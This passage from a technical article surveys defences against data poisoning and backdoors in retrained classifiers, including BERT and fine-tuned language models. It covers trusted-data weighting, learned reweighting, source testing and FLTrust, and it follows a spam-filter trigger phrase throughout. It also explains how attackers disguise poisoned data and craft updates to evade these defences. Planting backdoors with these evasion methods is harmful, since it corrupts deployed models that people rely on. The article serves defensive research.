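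However, an attacker who sends 450 poisoned messages instead of 50 gets the 88% back, because nine times as many messages at a ninth of the weight have the same effect. A penalty ten times weaker would also let the original 50 succeed at α = 0.9. In this example, the extra weight multiplies the number of messages needed for the same effect by a fixed factor of nine. Whether that is enough depends on the penalty and on how many messages the attacker can send.

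*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a more general result for models with features that normal data never uses, such as "harbour ledger" here. An attacker who adds such a feature to enough mislabelled training examples can make the model give the wrong answer on most new inputs that contain it. The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so they can be a vanishingly small share of the training set.

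The proof covers unweighted training that finds a model with no errors on the training set. The conclusion also holds with weights, since such a model has the lowest possible weighted error for any α below 1. The attacker also doesn't need to know what the clean data looks like. In a linear model with many more dimensions than the data uses, a random direction will probably work as a trigger.

Manoj and Blum measure this weakness by memorisation capacity, which is roughly the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a model could label in any way without changing its answers on normal data. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor of this kind can succeed. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) adds that a larger capacity could let an attacker plant several triggers with different effects. Capacity depends on the type of model and the normal data,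 so the company can't reduce it by raising α.

The company could reduce the danger by adding spam messages that contain the trigger, "harbour ledger", to the trusted set. At α = 0.9, each trusted message counts as much as 81 live ones, so a single trusted spam message with the phrase would outweigh all 50 poisoned ones. At α = 0.5, it would take six. But the company would have to know or guess the phrase first. A large network might also fit both the trusted and the poisoned messages, by learning to recognise the few trusted ones individually.

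### Why weights can stop mattering in large networks

Statisticians call this kind of training importance weighting. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes a standard use, which is to correct training data in which some kinds of input are too common or too rare. This use assumes that a given input has the same right label in training as in deployment. An attacker who mislabels messages breaks this assumption.

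Giving trusted data more weight also relies on the model having to trade accuracy on some training examples for accuracy on others, which it doesn't have to do if it can fit them all. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) illustrates this with two interlocking crescents of points. Logistic regression can draw only a straight boundary between them, and the boundary's position still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data. A small neural network separated the crescents completely, and its final boundary didn't depend on the weights.

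Many boundaries can fit every training example, and the usual training method favours one of them. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified examples rise, so training keeps increasing those scores. When a score s is large, the example's loss is roughly e^(−s). The examples closest to the boundary have the lowest scores, so they soon account for almost all of the remaining loss. Training therefore moves the boundary until it is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Researchers call this the maximum-margin boundary.

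Multiplying an example's loss by 81 has the same effect as lowering its score by 4.4, the natural logarithm of 81. This matters a lot when scores are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 100. For example, a filter might judge messages by a single number, with one legitimate message at +1 and one trusted spam message at −1. With equal weights, the boundary lies at 0. If the spam message counts 81 times, the boundary shifts towards the legitimate message by 2.2/R, where R is how steeply the scores rise. The shift is 0.44 when R is 5, but only 0.022 when R is 100.

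*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter argument for the same conclusion. Giving an example a weight of 81 is equivalent to putting 81 copies of it in the training set. The copies all lie at the same point, so they don't change which boundary is farthest from the nearest points.

### What Byrd and Lipton found

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether practical networks behave this way. They trained an image classifier for 1,000 epochs to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They weighted one class against the other at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256.

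Early in training, networks with more weight on dogs labelled more of the test images as dogs. This difference faded, and by the end the weights had no clear relation to the share labelled as dogs. To compare predictions on individual images, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs at each weighting. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted votes agreed. Among runs with the same weights but different random starting points, 78% agreed. The voting removes some of the randomness, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that the weights mattered more than chance did.

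The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model released in 2018, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights the results took more than 100 epochs to settle. In all the experiments, the effect of the weights began to fade long after the network had learned to classify every training example correctly.

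In the experiment closest to poisoning, Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of the cats and dogs. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. But Byrd and Lipton assigned the weights by class, so the experiment didn't test whether giving more weight to correctly labelled examples would protect a network from mislabelled ones. In Vo's smaller replication, with three runs per setting, the effect of the weights on cats and dogs had disappeared by about epoch 230.

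Byrd and Lipton also looked for ways to preserve the effect:

- **Early stopping**, which means ending training before the network has settled, kept much of it.
- **L2 regularisation**, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of it. The penalty stops the scores from growing without limit.
- **Dropout**, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no difference. It doesn't penalise large parameters.
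- **Batch normalisation**, which rescales values inside the network, also preserved some of the effect in one design. The researchers couldn't explain why.

With the first two methods, the same α = 0.9 could have a strong or a weak effect depending on when training stops or how large the penalty is. Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point or the penalty size.

When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or some of the dogs from the training data, the network labelled more test images as the class that was now larger, and weighting the smaller class to compensate didn't restore the balance. The company could apply this by training on all 10,000 trusted messages and a random 10,000 of the live ones. The trusted set would then make up half the data, and only five or six of the poisoned messages would remain on average, but the company would discard eight-ninths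 of the live data. It would have to choose the live messages at random, because a rule based on message content could create the kind of gap that Cursor found when it discarded invalid tool calls.

### What the later theory requires

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, weights don't change the margin a network eventually reaches. The loss must shrink exponentially as confidence grows, as cross-entropy does. Multiplying all the network's parameters by a constant must multiply its output by a power of that constant, which rules out some common components. The network must also fit all the training data, and any penalty on large parameters must be very weak. When a linear model can't separate all the examples, the weights do affect where it puts the boundary.

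The proof also requires every weight to be above zero, so it does not cover α = 1, where the poisoned labels have no effect on training. At α = 0.999, a network that meets the conditions still learns the poisoned labels if it trains for long enough. The first limit derived above remains true, but it does not help, because a network that fits all the data already has the lowest possible trusted loss.

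*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to weights that change during training, including some forms of learned reweighting, for linear models and extremely wide neural networks. The reasoning is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss. Each training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If no input is a combination of the others, only one solution that the model can reach this way fits every example. Changing the weights changes the path training takes, but it still ends at that solution.

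Their results also show that a penalty must be strong enough to clearly worsen the model's performance on the training data. Otherwise, the outcome stays close to that of unweighted training. So weighting can restrain the company's filter only if the filter no longer fits some honest live messages. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes training without early stopping, but they add that methods of this kind often bring no significant improvement in real applications even with early stopping.

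Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. They replaced the exponential tail of cross-entropy with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/s. In the one-number example above, this loss puts the boundary at 0.8 however steep the scores become, so the trusted message is nine times as far from the boundary as the live one. They proved that weights keep their effect under such losses in linear models. In experiments with neural networks, their loss improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

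A fixed weight on trusted data could help when trusted and live messages lie on opposite sides of a disputed boundary. It would do much less against the phrase "harbour ledger", because no trusted message contains it and a network trained with the new loss still fits every example, including the 50 poisoned ones.

### Short fine-tuning of language models

Data weights may matter more in language models, because developers usually stop fine-tuning long before the weights' effect would fade. Xu and colleagues' result for linear models suggests that the fading can be slow. Their bound on the remaining distance from the maximum-margin boundary is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million.

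LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned BERT to recognise toxic online comments and gave the rarer class almost eight times the normal weight. They trained until the training loss was close to zero. Accuracy on the group of comments that the model handled worst fell sharply along the way and ended no higher than without weighting. The researchers believe that the model overfitted the few examples with the most weight, and they found that carefully chosen early stopping seemed to reduce the problem. A company that counts each trusted message 81 times runs a similar risk, particularly if its trusted set is small.

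More recent work on larger language models treats giving some data extra weight as useful. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports substantial gains on mathematics tests after the researchers repeated selected examples while fine-tuning small language models. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls weighting whole domains of data "critically important" for training. A fixed weight on trusted data is the simplest case of domain weighting, with trusted and untrusted data as the two domains.

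These results show that giving some data more weight can change what a language model learns in a realistic amount of training. The experiments involved no planted backdoor, so they don't show whether weighting protects the model. Some weighting rules could help an attacker. *DataFlex* (2026) describes one that gives more weight to examples with a higher loss and improves performance on ordinary data. A mislabelled message tends to have a high loss, so this rule would often give it extra influence.

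The operator can also retrain only a small part of the network. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting when the operator retrains just the last layer and has more examples than adjustable parameters. The model then generally can't fit every example, so it must again trade some off against others, which weighting depends on. The trigger problem remains if the last layer can pick out "harbour ledger" from what the frozen layers already represent.

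In a short run, the weight on trusted data probably slows a backdoor. At α = 0.9, each poisoned message has a ninth of its normal effect on a training step, so the attacker needs roughly nine times as many messages to progress at the same rate.

Even this may be optimistic with Adam, which developers often use to train language models. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. Suppose a rare word in the trigger has its own parameters that only poisoned messages affect. Dividing the loss on those messages by nine makes their gradients nine times smaller, but Adam then divides by a number that is also nine times smaller, so the step stays almost the same. Most parameters also respond to other messages, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. Sampling live messages less often partly avoids the problem, because the model then sees the trigger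 fewer times.

Short training runs add up if the company starts each week's training from last week's filter. Each week's run makes another few passes over any poisoned messages still in the data, and the backdoor can keep growing.

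## Can the trusted set decide which live examples to believe?

A trusted set can help an operator find live examples with wrong labels, but it is of little use for finding backdoors, because a backdoor can leave the model's answer on every trusted example unchanged. A fixed weight treats all 90,000 live messages in the running example alike. Learned reweighting instead uses the trusted set to give each message its own weight, anywhere from zero to full.

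### A trial step before each real one

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, introduced the basic algorithm. Ordinary training adjusts the model after each small batch of examples. Their version adds a rehearsal to every batch:

1. Give each live example in the batch an adjustable weight, and work out how training on the weighted batch would change the model.
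2. Measure the loss of this trial model on trusted examples.
3. Calculate how the trusted loss would respond if each live example's weight rose slightly. Examples that would lower the loss get a weight in proportion to their effect, and examples that would raise it get zero.
4. Discard the trial model, scale the weights so that they add up to one, and train the real model on the reweighted batch.

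Step 3 in effect compares gradients. If a live example and the trusted set would move the model's parameters in similar directions, the example gains weight. In a simple neural network, the comparison multiplies the similarity of the inputs to each layer by the similarity of the corrections, then adds up the results across layers. A live message can therefore gain or lose weight only through what it has in common with trusted messages.

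The rehearsal makes training take about three times as long. Ren and colleagues proved that it keeps the trusted loss from ever rising, whatever live batches arrive, provided that the loss is smooth, the steps are small enough and every step uses the whole trusted set. Like the first limit on a fixed weight, this guarantee covers only the trusted loss, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the trusted set.

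### Results on wrong labels

Ren and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They randomly changed 40% of the labels and used 1,000 correctly labelled images as the trusted set. Ordinary training reached 68% accuracy and learned reweighting reached 87%, but random weights that ignored the trusted set reached 86%. Most of the gain in this test therefore didn't depend on identifying the wrong labels. The researchers suggest that random weights make it harder for a network to memorise its training data.

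Their other test is closer to poisoning, because every wrong label named the same class, as an attacker's labels might. Ordinary training reached 60% accuracy, random weights 70%, and learned reweighting 87% with only ten trusted images per class. A simpler method, stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the same 100 trusted images, reached 85%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, learned reweighting beat this simpler method by more, 59% to 55%.

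*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaced the separate weights with a small network that takes an example's current loss as its only input and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The operator trains this network with the same kind of trial step, so the trusted set determines how weight depends on loss. The trained network gave high-loss examples less weight when many labels were wrong and more weight when some classes were rare. On a million shopping photographs with unreliable labels, the weight rose with the loss at first and then fell.

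Shu and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training, using 1,000 trusted images and random wrong labels:

| Data and share of labels changed | Ordinary training | Separate weights | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 95.6% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 68.1% | 86.9% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 53.1% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 30.9% | 48.2% | 58.8% |

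Both methods lowered accuracy somewhat when all the labels were right. They also need a clean trusted set. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *META-SIFT* that 20 wrong labels among 100 trusted images cut Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy from 91% to 82%.

### When the model already fits the trusted set

Learned reweighting can stop working late in training. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, explained why by analysing how the weights change. In plain terms, each step does the following:

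change in weight = β × (live error) × sum over trusted examples of (similarity × trusted error).

Here β is a fixed step size, and an error is the model's output minus the output specified by the label. Two examples have positive similarity when raising the model's output on one also raises it on the other. An example gains weight when its error and its similarity to trusted examples imply that training on it would reduce the error on those trusted examples.

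Suppose the message filter is meant to output +1 for legitimate mail and −1 for spam, and starts by outputting 0 for every message. Its error on a trusted parcel scam is then +1. If a spammer sends a similar scam and marks it legitimate, the error on that message is −1. The similarity is positive and the errors have opposite signs, so their product is negative and the message loses weight. If an honest user marks the same scam as spam, both errors are +1 and the message gains weight.

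Zhang and colleagues proved that training then passes through three phases. During alignment, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0. This takes about 1/(*m*βγ) steps, where *m* is the number of trusted examples and γ is the minimum strength of similarity the proof assumes. During filtering, the weights stay there while the model learns from the correct examples and its errors on the trusted examples shrink. Every change in weight is multiplied by those errors. In the third phase, they are so small that approximations in the calculation can outweigh them. The method can then no longer tell correct labels from wrong ones, and mislabelled examples are not guaranteed to stay at 0.

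The filtering phase is a partial answer to Zhai and colleagues, who showed that many kinds of reweighting end at the same solution as ordinary training. Their proof assumes that every weight settles above zero, but during filtering the weights of mislabelled examples reach zero and can stay there for a long time.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The network must be very wide, output zero at the start of training and learn in small steps. The proof covers two classes and a squared-error loss. Examples of the same class must have a similarity above γ, and examples of different classes must have a similarity below −γ. Zhang and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if these values are shifted by a constant.

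The experiments fit the theory. On a task with two handwritten digits, the weights went through the three phases, and the weights of mislabelled images rose slightly above zero late in training. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy peaked at 85.6% but ended at 74.5%. Accuracy would fall like this if the weights stopped separating correct labels from wrong ones late in training, but accuracy figures alone can't show that the weights caused the fall.

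These findings are for models trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues did not test retraining, but their findings suggest that a deployed model that already fits its trusted set may start with almost no signal for telling good live data from bad. The company's filter has trained on the trusted messages in earlier rounds, so it may begin this week's round in the third phase, skipping the first two. If its trusted errors average 0.02 instead of 1, the weight of a live message with a given error changes 50 times more slowly. The problem is worst for new kinds of message, because the filter has a large error on them and little basis for deciding whether the label or its own prediction is wrong.

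The original algorithm could hide this weakness because it scales the weights in each batch to add up to one. This would turn tiny, largely accidental differences into full-sized weights.

The signal can return if live data makes the model's errors on trusted examples grow again. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that learned weights can work on language models that developers have already trained to behave safely. Its algorithm ranks fine-tuning data of the kind that customers might supply by training two copies of the model. One copy learns from the weighted customer data alone, while the other also learns from trusted examples of safe answers. If the copy with trusted data fits a customer example worse than the other copy does, the example drops in the ranking. The copies start out identical, so these differences appear only during training.

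The operator then fine-tunes on the top-ranked examples. Compared with choosing examples at random, this raised the resulting model's win rate in comparisons of answers by 8.5% for one model and 9.7% for another. The approach relies on Shen and colleagues' expectation that learning from harmful examples raises the loss on safe ones.

An operator could also preserve the signal by training from scratch in every round, though this would take more time and computing. Another option is to hold some trusted examples back from training, so that the model's errors on them stay larger. Ren and colleagues instead assume that the training data includes the trusted examples.

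The choice of trusted examples matters too. Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024), in *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, compared easy, random and hard examples for guiding the weights. They judged difficulty by how much higher a first model scored the right label than the highest-scoring wrong one. Accuracy was consistently lowest with easy examples and highest with hard ones, and a more elaborate version gained about one percentage point on ImageNet, a large image collection. They did not study attacks. An operator who copied the idea would need to pick the hard examples from vetted data, because the hardest live messages may be the poisoned ones.

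Zhang and colleagues' method raises an example's weight if it resembles trusted examples with the same label, and lowers it if it resembles trusted examples with a different label. With 2,000 trusted images and half the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, it reached 87.0% accuracy, against 78.2% for ordinary training. Because the method doesn't use the model's errors on the trusted set, its signal shouldn't fade as the model learns that set, so it may suit retraining better than methods that do.

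### Why a trigger is harder to catch than a wrong label

Random label errors conflict with the trusted set, as the mislabelled parcel scam did, so the trial step exposes them.

Learned reweighting would probably also give the 50 "harbour ledger" messages a weight of zero, at least early in training from scratch, because they resemble trusted spam apart from the trigger. This is an advantage over a fixed weight.

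But the attacker can remove the conflict. In the filter that adds up a score for each word or phrase, "harbour ledger" doesn't affect a message's weight, because no trusted message contains it. Suppose each typical spam word counts −1 towards the weight and each everyday word counts +1. A message with six spam words totals −6 and gets no weight. If the attacker adds eight everyday words, the total becomes +2 and the filter trains on the message. Training then raises the trigger's score and, as with a fixed weight, no trusted message pushes it back down.

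The attacker could also put the trigger phrase into legitimate messages with correct labels. Apart from the phrase, these messages are consistent with the trusted set, so the algorithm has no basis for rejecting them.

Such disguises make the poison less efficient. If the scores of the other words in a message labelled legitimate add up to −4, the message's push on the trigger's score starts at 0.98 and is still 0.5 when that score reaches 4. If they add up to 0, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.018 over the same range. The attacker therefore needs more messages or more rounds of training, but the trigger's score can still climb high enough to let spam through.

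Neural networks show a similar separation between poisoned and clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) measured how much each training image influenced a model's output on other images. Poisoned images generally influenced other poisoned images more than clean ones. A trusted set contains only clean images, so the loss on it reflects the weaker influence that poisoned images have on clean ones.

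Another weakness of Meta-Weight-Net is that it weights each example by its loss alone. The rule that works best against random label errors gives the most weight to low-loss examples. Once a network has learned a trigger, the poisoned examples have a low loss, so this rule gives them more weight than honest messages of an unfamiliar kind, which have a high loss.

Loss isn't a dependable sign of poison in either direction. Zeng and colleagues tried selecting clean images by favouring those with a high loss early in training. Against one backdoor that left the labels correct, 82% of the selected images were clean, compared with the 90% expected from a random choice. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that a network trained from scratch learned poisoned images faster than clean ones. This was no longer true when the researchers retrained only the last few layers of a traffic-sign classifier.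 None of the 1,960 training images with the lowest loss was poisoned. Whether a loss-based rule favours the attacker may therefore depend on how much of the model the operator retrains.

Learned reweighting can also suppress honest corrections. For example, a new scam may closely imitate a bank's real notices, which appear in the trusted set as legitimate mail. When users correctly report the scam as spam, their reports conflict with those trusted messages and may lose weight. The operator is retraining so that the model learns about new scams, but the trusted set could slow that learning until someone updates it.

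### Tests against backdoors

Few studies have directly tested learned reweighting against backdoors. Ren et al., Shu et al. and Zhang et al. tested it on wrong labels, and the first two also tested it on rare classes, but none measured an attack success rate. High accuracy despite 60% wrong labels is weak evidence that reweighting would stop a backdoor planted with a few dozen examples containing a trigger.

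The closest test is by Zeng and colleagues, who adapted a fast reweighting algorithm to find clean examples without a trusted set. Their method, Meta-Sift, searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does badly on the other. This should group the poisoned examples together, because a model trained only on clean data makes large errors on them. Meta-Sift weights every example, repeats the process with several separately trained models and keeps the examples with the highest combined weights. The researchers report that it could select sets with no poisoned examples in tests on four datasets and twelve attack settings, including backdoors.

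Finding a small clean set is easier than protecting a retraining round. Meta-Sift can leave out any doubtful example, because other defences may need a clean set smaller than 1% of the data, but the company wants to train on most of its live messages, including unfamiliar ones. Selecting only clean examples is also less impressive when poison is rare. If the company chose 1,000 of its 90,000 live messages at random, it would have about a 57% chance of picking none of the 50 poisoned ones.

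*Secure Transfer Learning* tested two other detectors that use trusted data, CT and ASSET. CT trains a model to fit the suspect data while making it unlearn the trusted examples, so the suspect examples it still fits well should be the poisoned ones. ASSET takes a similar approach. When the researchers retrained only the last layers of the classifier, neither detector found enough of the poison to produce a clean model, even for two simple and well-known backdoors. With so few layers to adjust, the model couldn't unlearn clean images properly, and many of them remained among the examples it fit best. This failure matters to an operator who retrains only part of a network to save money, although these detectors don't set weights as learned reweighting does.

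Tests with adaptive attackers, who design their poison around the weighting rule, are even rarer. A realistic test would start from a deployed model that already fits its trusted set and let the attacker disguise the poisoned messages with everyday words. It would then measure the attack success rate over several retraining rounds, along with the weights given to the poisoned messages.

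## Is it better to weight users and sources than single examples?

When a hostile user sends enough bad data to stand out, judging live data by its source works better than judging each example alone. In one chatbot experiment, checking both the user and the message usually gave the best results. None of these methods reliably stops a backdoor, and an attacker can weaken them by opening many accounts or behaving well most of the time.

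### Testing one message at a time

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most telling words in a new message. The researchers assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all the mail it receives. They also assumed that the attacker could write some of that mail, but that the organisation always correctly labelled the attacker's messages as spam.

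The dictionary attack, the earlier example of indiscriminate poisoning, uses spam full of everyday words to make the retrained filter block legitimate mail. The researchers added 101 such messages to 10,000 others, so the attacker controlled about 1% of the training messages. When the attack used a list of 90,000 words from online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they contained about six times as many words as all the other mail.

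The focused attack blocks one particular message that the attacker expects someone else to send. For example, a dishonest contractor could send spam full of a rival's product and staff names, so that the filter blocks the rival's bid. With 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's decision on 60% of targets.

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called "reject on negative impact". For each new message, the operator trains a small filter with the message and another without it, then compares their errors on held-out mail with known labels. If the message causes many more errors, the operator leaves it out of training. In a first test, the defence rejected every dictionary-attack message and no ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the filter's correct decisions on 50 held-out messages by an average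 of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced them by at most 4.4.

The defence missed the focused attack. A dictionary attack affects almost all mail, including the held-out messages, but a focused attack harms one future message that may resemble none of them. In a fuller test, reported in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), the defence removed 7% of focused-attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even then, only 21% of the targeted messages reached the inbox.

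The defence also rejected about 3% of honest mail and made training take roughly 100 times as long. Barreno and colleagues warned that it might reject correct reports of a new kind of spam, because such spam can look more like legitimate mail than like earlier spam.

The 50 "harbour ledger" messages would probably pass this test too. One message among 100,000 also has almost no measurable effect, so the researchers could measure it only by training on very small samples, of 20 messages in the first study and 100 in the second.

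### Testing groups of examples

Testing many examples from the same source together makes their effect easier to measure. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) does this with provenance data, records of where each example came from. The operator groups live data by account, device, location or software version. For each group in turn, the operator trains one model with the group and one without it, and discards the group if the model trained without it is more accurate on the trusted set.

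Testing groups of examples needs far less computing than testing single examples. If the message filter's 90,000 live messages came from 9,000 accounts, the company would test 9,000 groups instead of 90,000 messages.

The method can also work without a trusted set. The operator splits the live data at random, trains on one half and tests on the other. When testing a group, the operator must remove that group's examples from both halves, because otherwise the operator would be using the attacker's wrong labels to judge whether the attacker's data is harmful.

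Baracaldo and colleagues illustrated this with 200 clean data points and 30 poisoned ones. Removing the poisoned points from the training half moved the model's boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the better model's predictions didn't match the poisoned labels in the test half. With the poisoned points removed from both halves, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, and the test correctly identified the source as hostile.

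In an experiment with a trusted set, the researchers simulated ten honest devices and two hostile ones, which together supplied 1,000 training examples. The poison cut accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Testing by device began to help once the trusted set had 120 examples, and with 280 it removed nearly all the poison. A version of the reject-on-negative-impact defense did much worse.

The benefit depended on how many devices were hostile. With 50 examples per device and 30% of devices hostile, the defence raised accuracy from 50% to 73%, compared with 93% for a model trained only on honest data. With 10% hostile, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 83%, possibly because it discarded honest devices by mistake.

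Keeping track of sources has a theoretical advantage. Earlier theorists had proved that if an attacker can change a fixed fraction of the examples in a single pool of data, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below twice that fraction, however large the pool. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that this limit does not apply if the attacker controls whole sources instead, provided that fewer than half are corrupt. The error can then approach the best possible as each source supplies more data. An operator who merges the sources into one pool before training loses this guarantee.

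Their proof assumes that all honest sources supply the same kind of data. It also concerns the error rate on normal inputs, which a backdoor hardly affects. The tests by Baracaldo and colleagues don't cover backdoors either, because their attacker wanted to lower overall accuracy. Even removing all 50 "harbour ledger" messages at once may leave accuracy on the trusted set unchanged.

### Weighting sources by their distance from trusted data

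An operator can also give a source partial weight instead of keeping or discarding it. Konstantinov and Lampert derived a rule for choosing the weights from their error bound, described earlier. The rule uses the bound's measure of discrepancy to compare each source with the trusted set. To estimate the discrepancy for a classifier with two labels, the operator flips the trusted labels and trains a model on them together with the source's data. If the model fits both, it agrees with the source's labels but disagrees with the original trusted labels, so the discrepancy is large.

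If source *i* has discrepancy dᵢ and supplies mᵢ examples, the operator chooses weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ).

The left-hand sum favours sources that resemble the trusted set. The square root favours spreading the weight over as much data as possible, because relying on a few examples makes the result less precise. The setting λ balances the two, and the operator chooses it by testing several values on trusted data. Suppose two sources supply 100 examples each and have discrepancies of 0.05 and 0.45. With λ = 10, they get 65% and 35% of the weight. With λ = 5, they get 84% and 16%, and with λ = 2.5 the second source gets none.

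Konstantinov and Lampert tested the rule on reviews of 957 Amazon products. The task was to tell positive reviews of one product from negative ones, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the other products. The weighted model had an error rate of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for merging all the reviews.

The advantage was clearer on animal photographs with 59 outside sources, 50 of them corrupted. Across 510 combinations of task and type of corruption, weighting was significantly better than merging the data in 468 and significantly better than using trusted data alone in 442. It was never significantly worse than either. When all 59 sources were corrupted, weighting did about as well as using trusted data alone.

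Unlike an accuracy test, this rule could catch an account that sends only "harbour ledger" messages. A good spam filter makes few errors on trusted mail but disagrees with nearly all of that account's labels, so the discrepancy is close to 1. If the account hides five poisoned messages among 95 honest ones, they add only about 0.05 to the discrepancy, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation in 100 messages. The rule is also of little use for accounts that send very few messages, because a flexible model can usually get one message wrong and almost everything else right. Any account with a single message therefore has a discrepancy near 1, whether or not it is honest.

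### FLTrust: scoring the direction of each update

With source weighting, an operator judges the data itself, but they can also judge how each source's data would change the model. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this for federated learning, in which users' devices keep their data private. At each step, a server sends the current model to the devices (or clients), each client trains it on local data, and the server combines their changes, called updates. The message-filter company could do something similar by calculating one update per user from its stored messages.

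The FLTrust server also calculates its own update, g₀, from a small trusted set. It gives client *i*, whose update is gᵢ, a trust score of

tᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)).

The cosine is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A client whose update points away from the server's therefore gets no weight. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes a weighted average:

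g = Σ tᵢ(‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖)gᵢ / Σ tᵢ.

Suppose a filter has only two parameters, one for ordinary words and one for "harbour ledger". The trusted set doesn't contain the phrase, so the server's update is (1, 0). An honest client sends (2, 0) and a hostile one sends (30, 40). A plain average would be (16, 20), mostly from the hostile client. Under FLTrust, the honest client gets a trust score of 1 and its update is rescaled to (1, 0). The hostile client gets a score of 0.6 and its update is rescaled to (0.6, 0.8). The weighted average is (0.85, 0.30).

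FLTrust cuts the change to the trigger's parameter from 20 to 0.30. If the attacker had sent (−30, 40), the trust score would have been zero and the attack would have failed. The attacker gets part of the backdoor accepted by including a push in the right direction on ordinary words. The remaining change can build up over many steps, as it can with a fixed weight.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, usually with 100 trusted examples and 20% hostile clients. The backdoor attack succeeded at most 3% of the time. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 100% under plain averaging. They also designed an attack specifically against FLTrust to raise the overall error rate. FLTrust withstood this attack when about 40% of clients were hostile on every dataset, and about 60% on three of them.

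The trusted set was more useful for scoring updates than for training. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on the 100 trusted examples had a 21% error rate, compared with 5% for FLTrust. When the server added its own update to the average with a trust score of 1, the error rate under the specially designed attack rose from 6% to 94%. Cao and colleagues attribute this increase to the small size of the trusted set.

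### Later attacks and tests

Researchers have since designed attacks that keep the trust score high. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) describes Faker, which adjusts a corrupted model's parameters so that FLTrust does not discard it. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) modifies existing attacks, whose updates often pointed more than 90 degrees away from the server's update and so got no weight. After the modification, they were about as close to the server's direction as honest updates, or closer, so FLTrust gave them as much weight or more.

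*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) finds that the effects of earlier attacks partly cancel out from one step to the next. Its own attack avoids this by pushing the model in the same direction over many steps.

These attackers can send the server any update they like. The message-filter company would calculate the updates itself, so its attackers would have to find messages that produce the update they want.

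Two tests from October 2026 had different results. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) retrained the last layer of a network that recognises sketches. The hostile clients poisoned their data but otherwise followed the rules. FLTrust cut the attack success rate from 21.9% to 1.8% when 30% of clients were hostile, and from 31.3% to 4.0% when half were.

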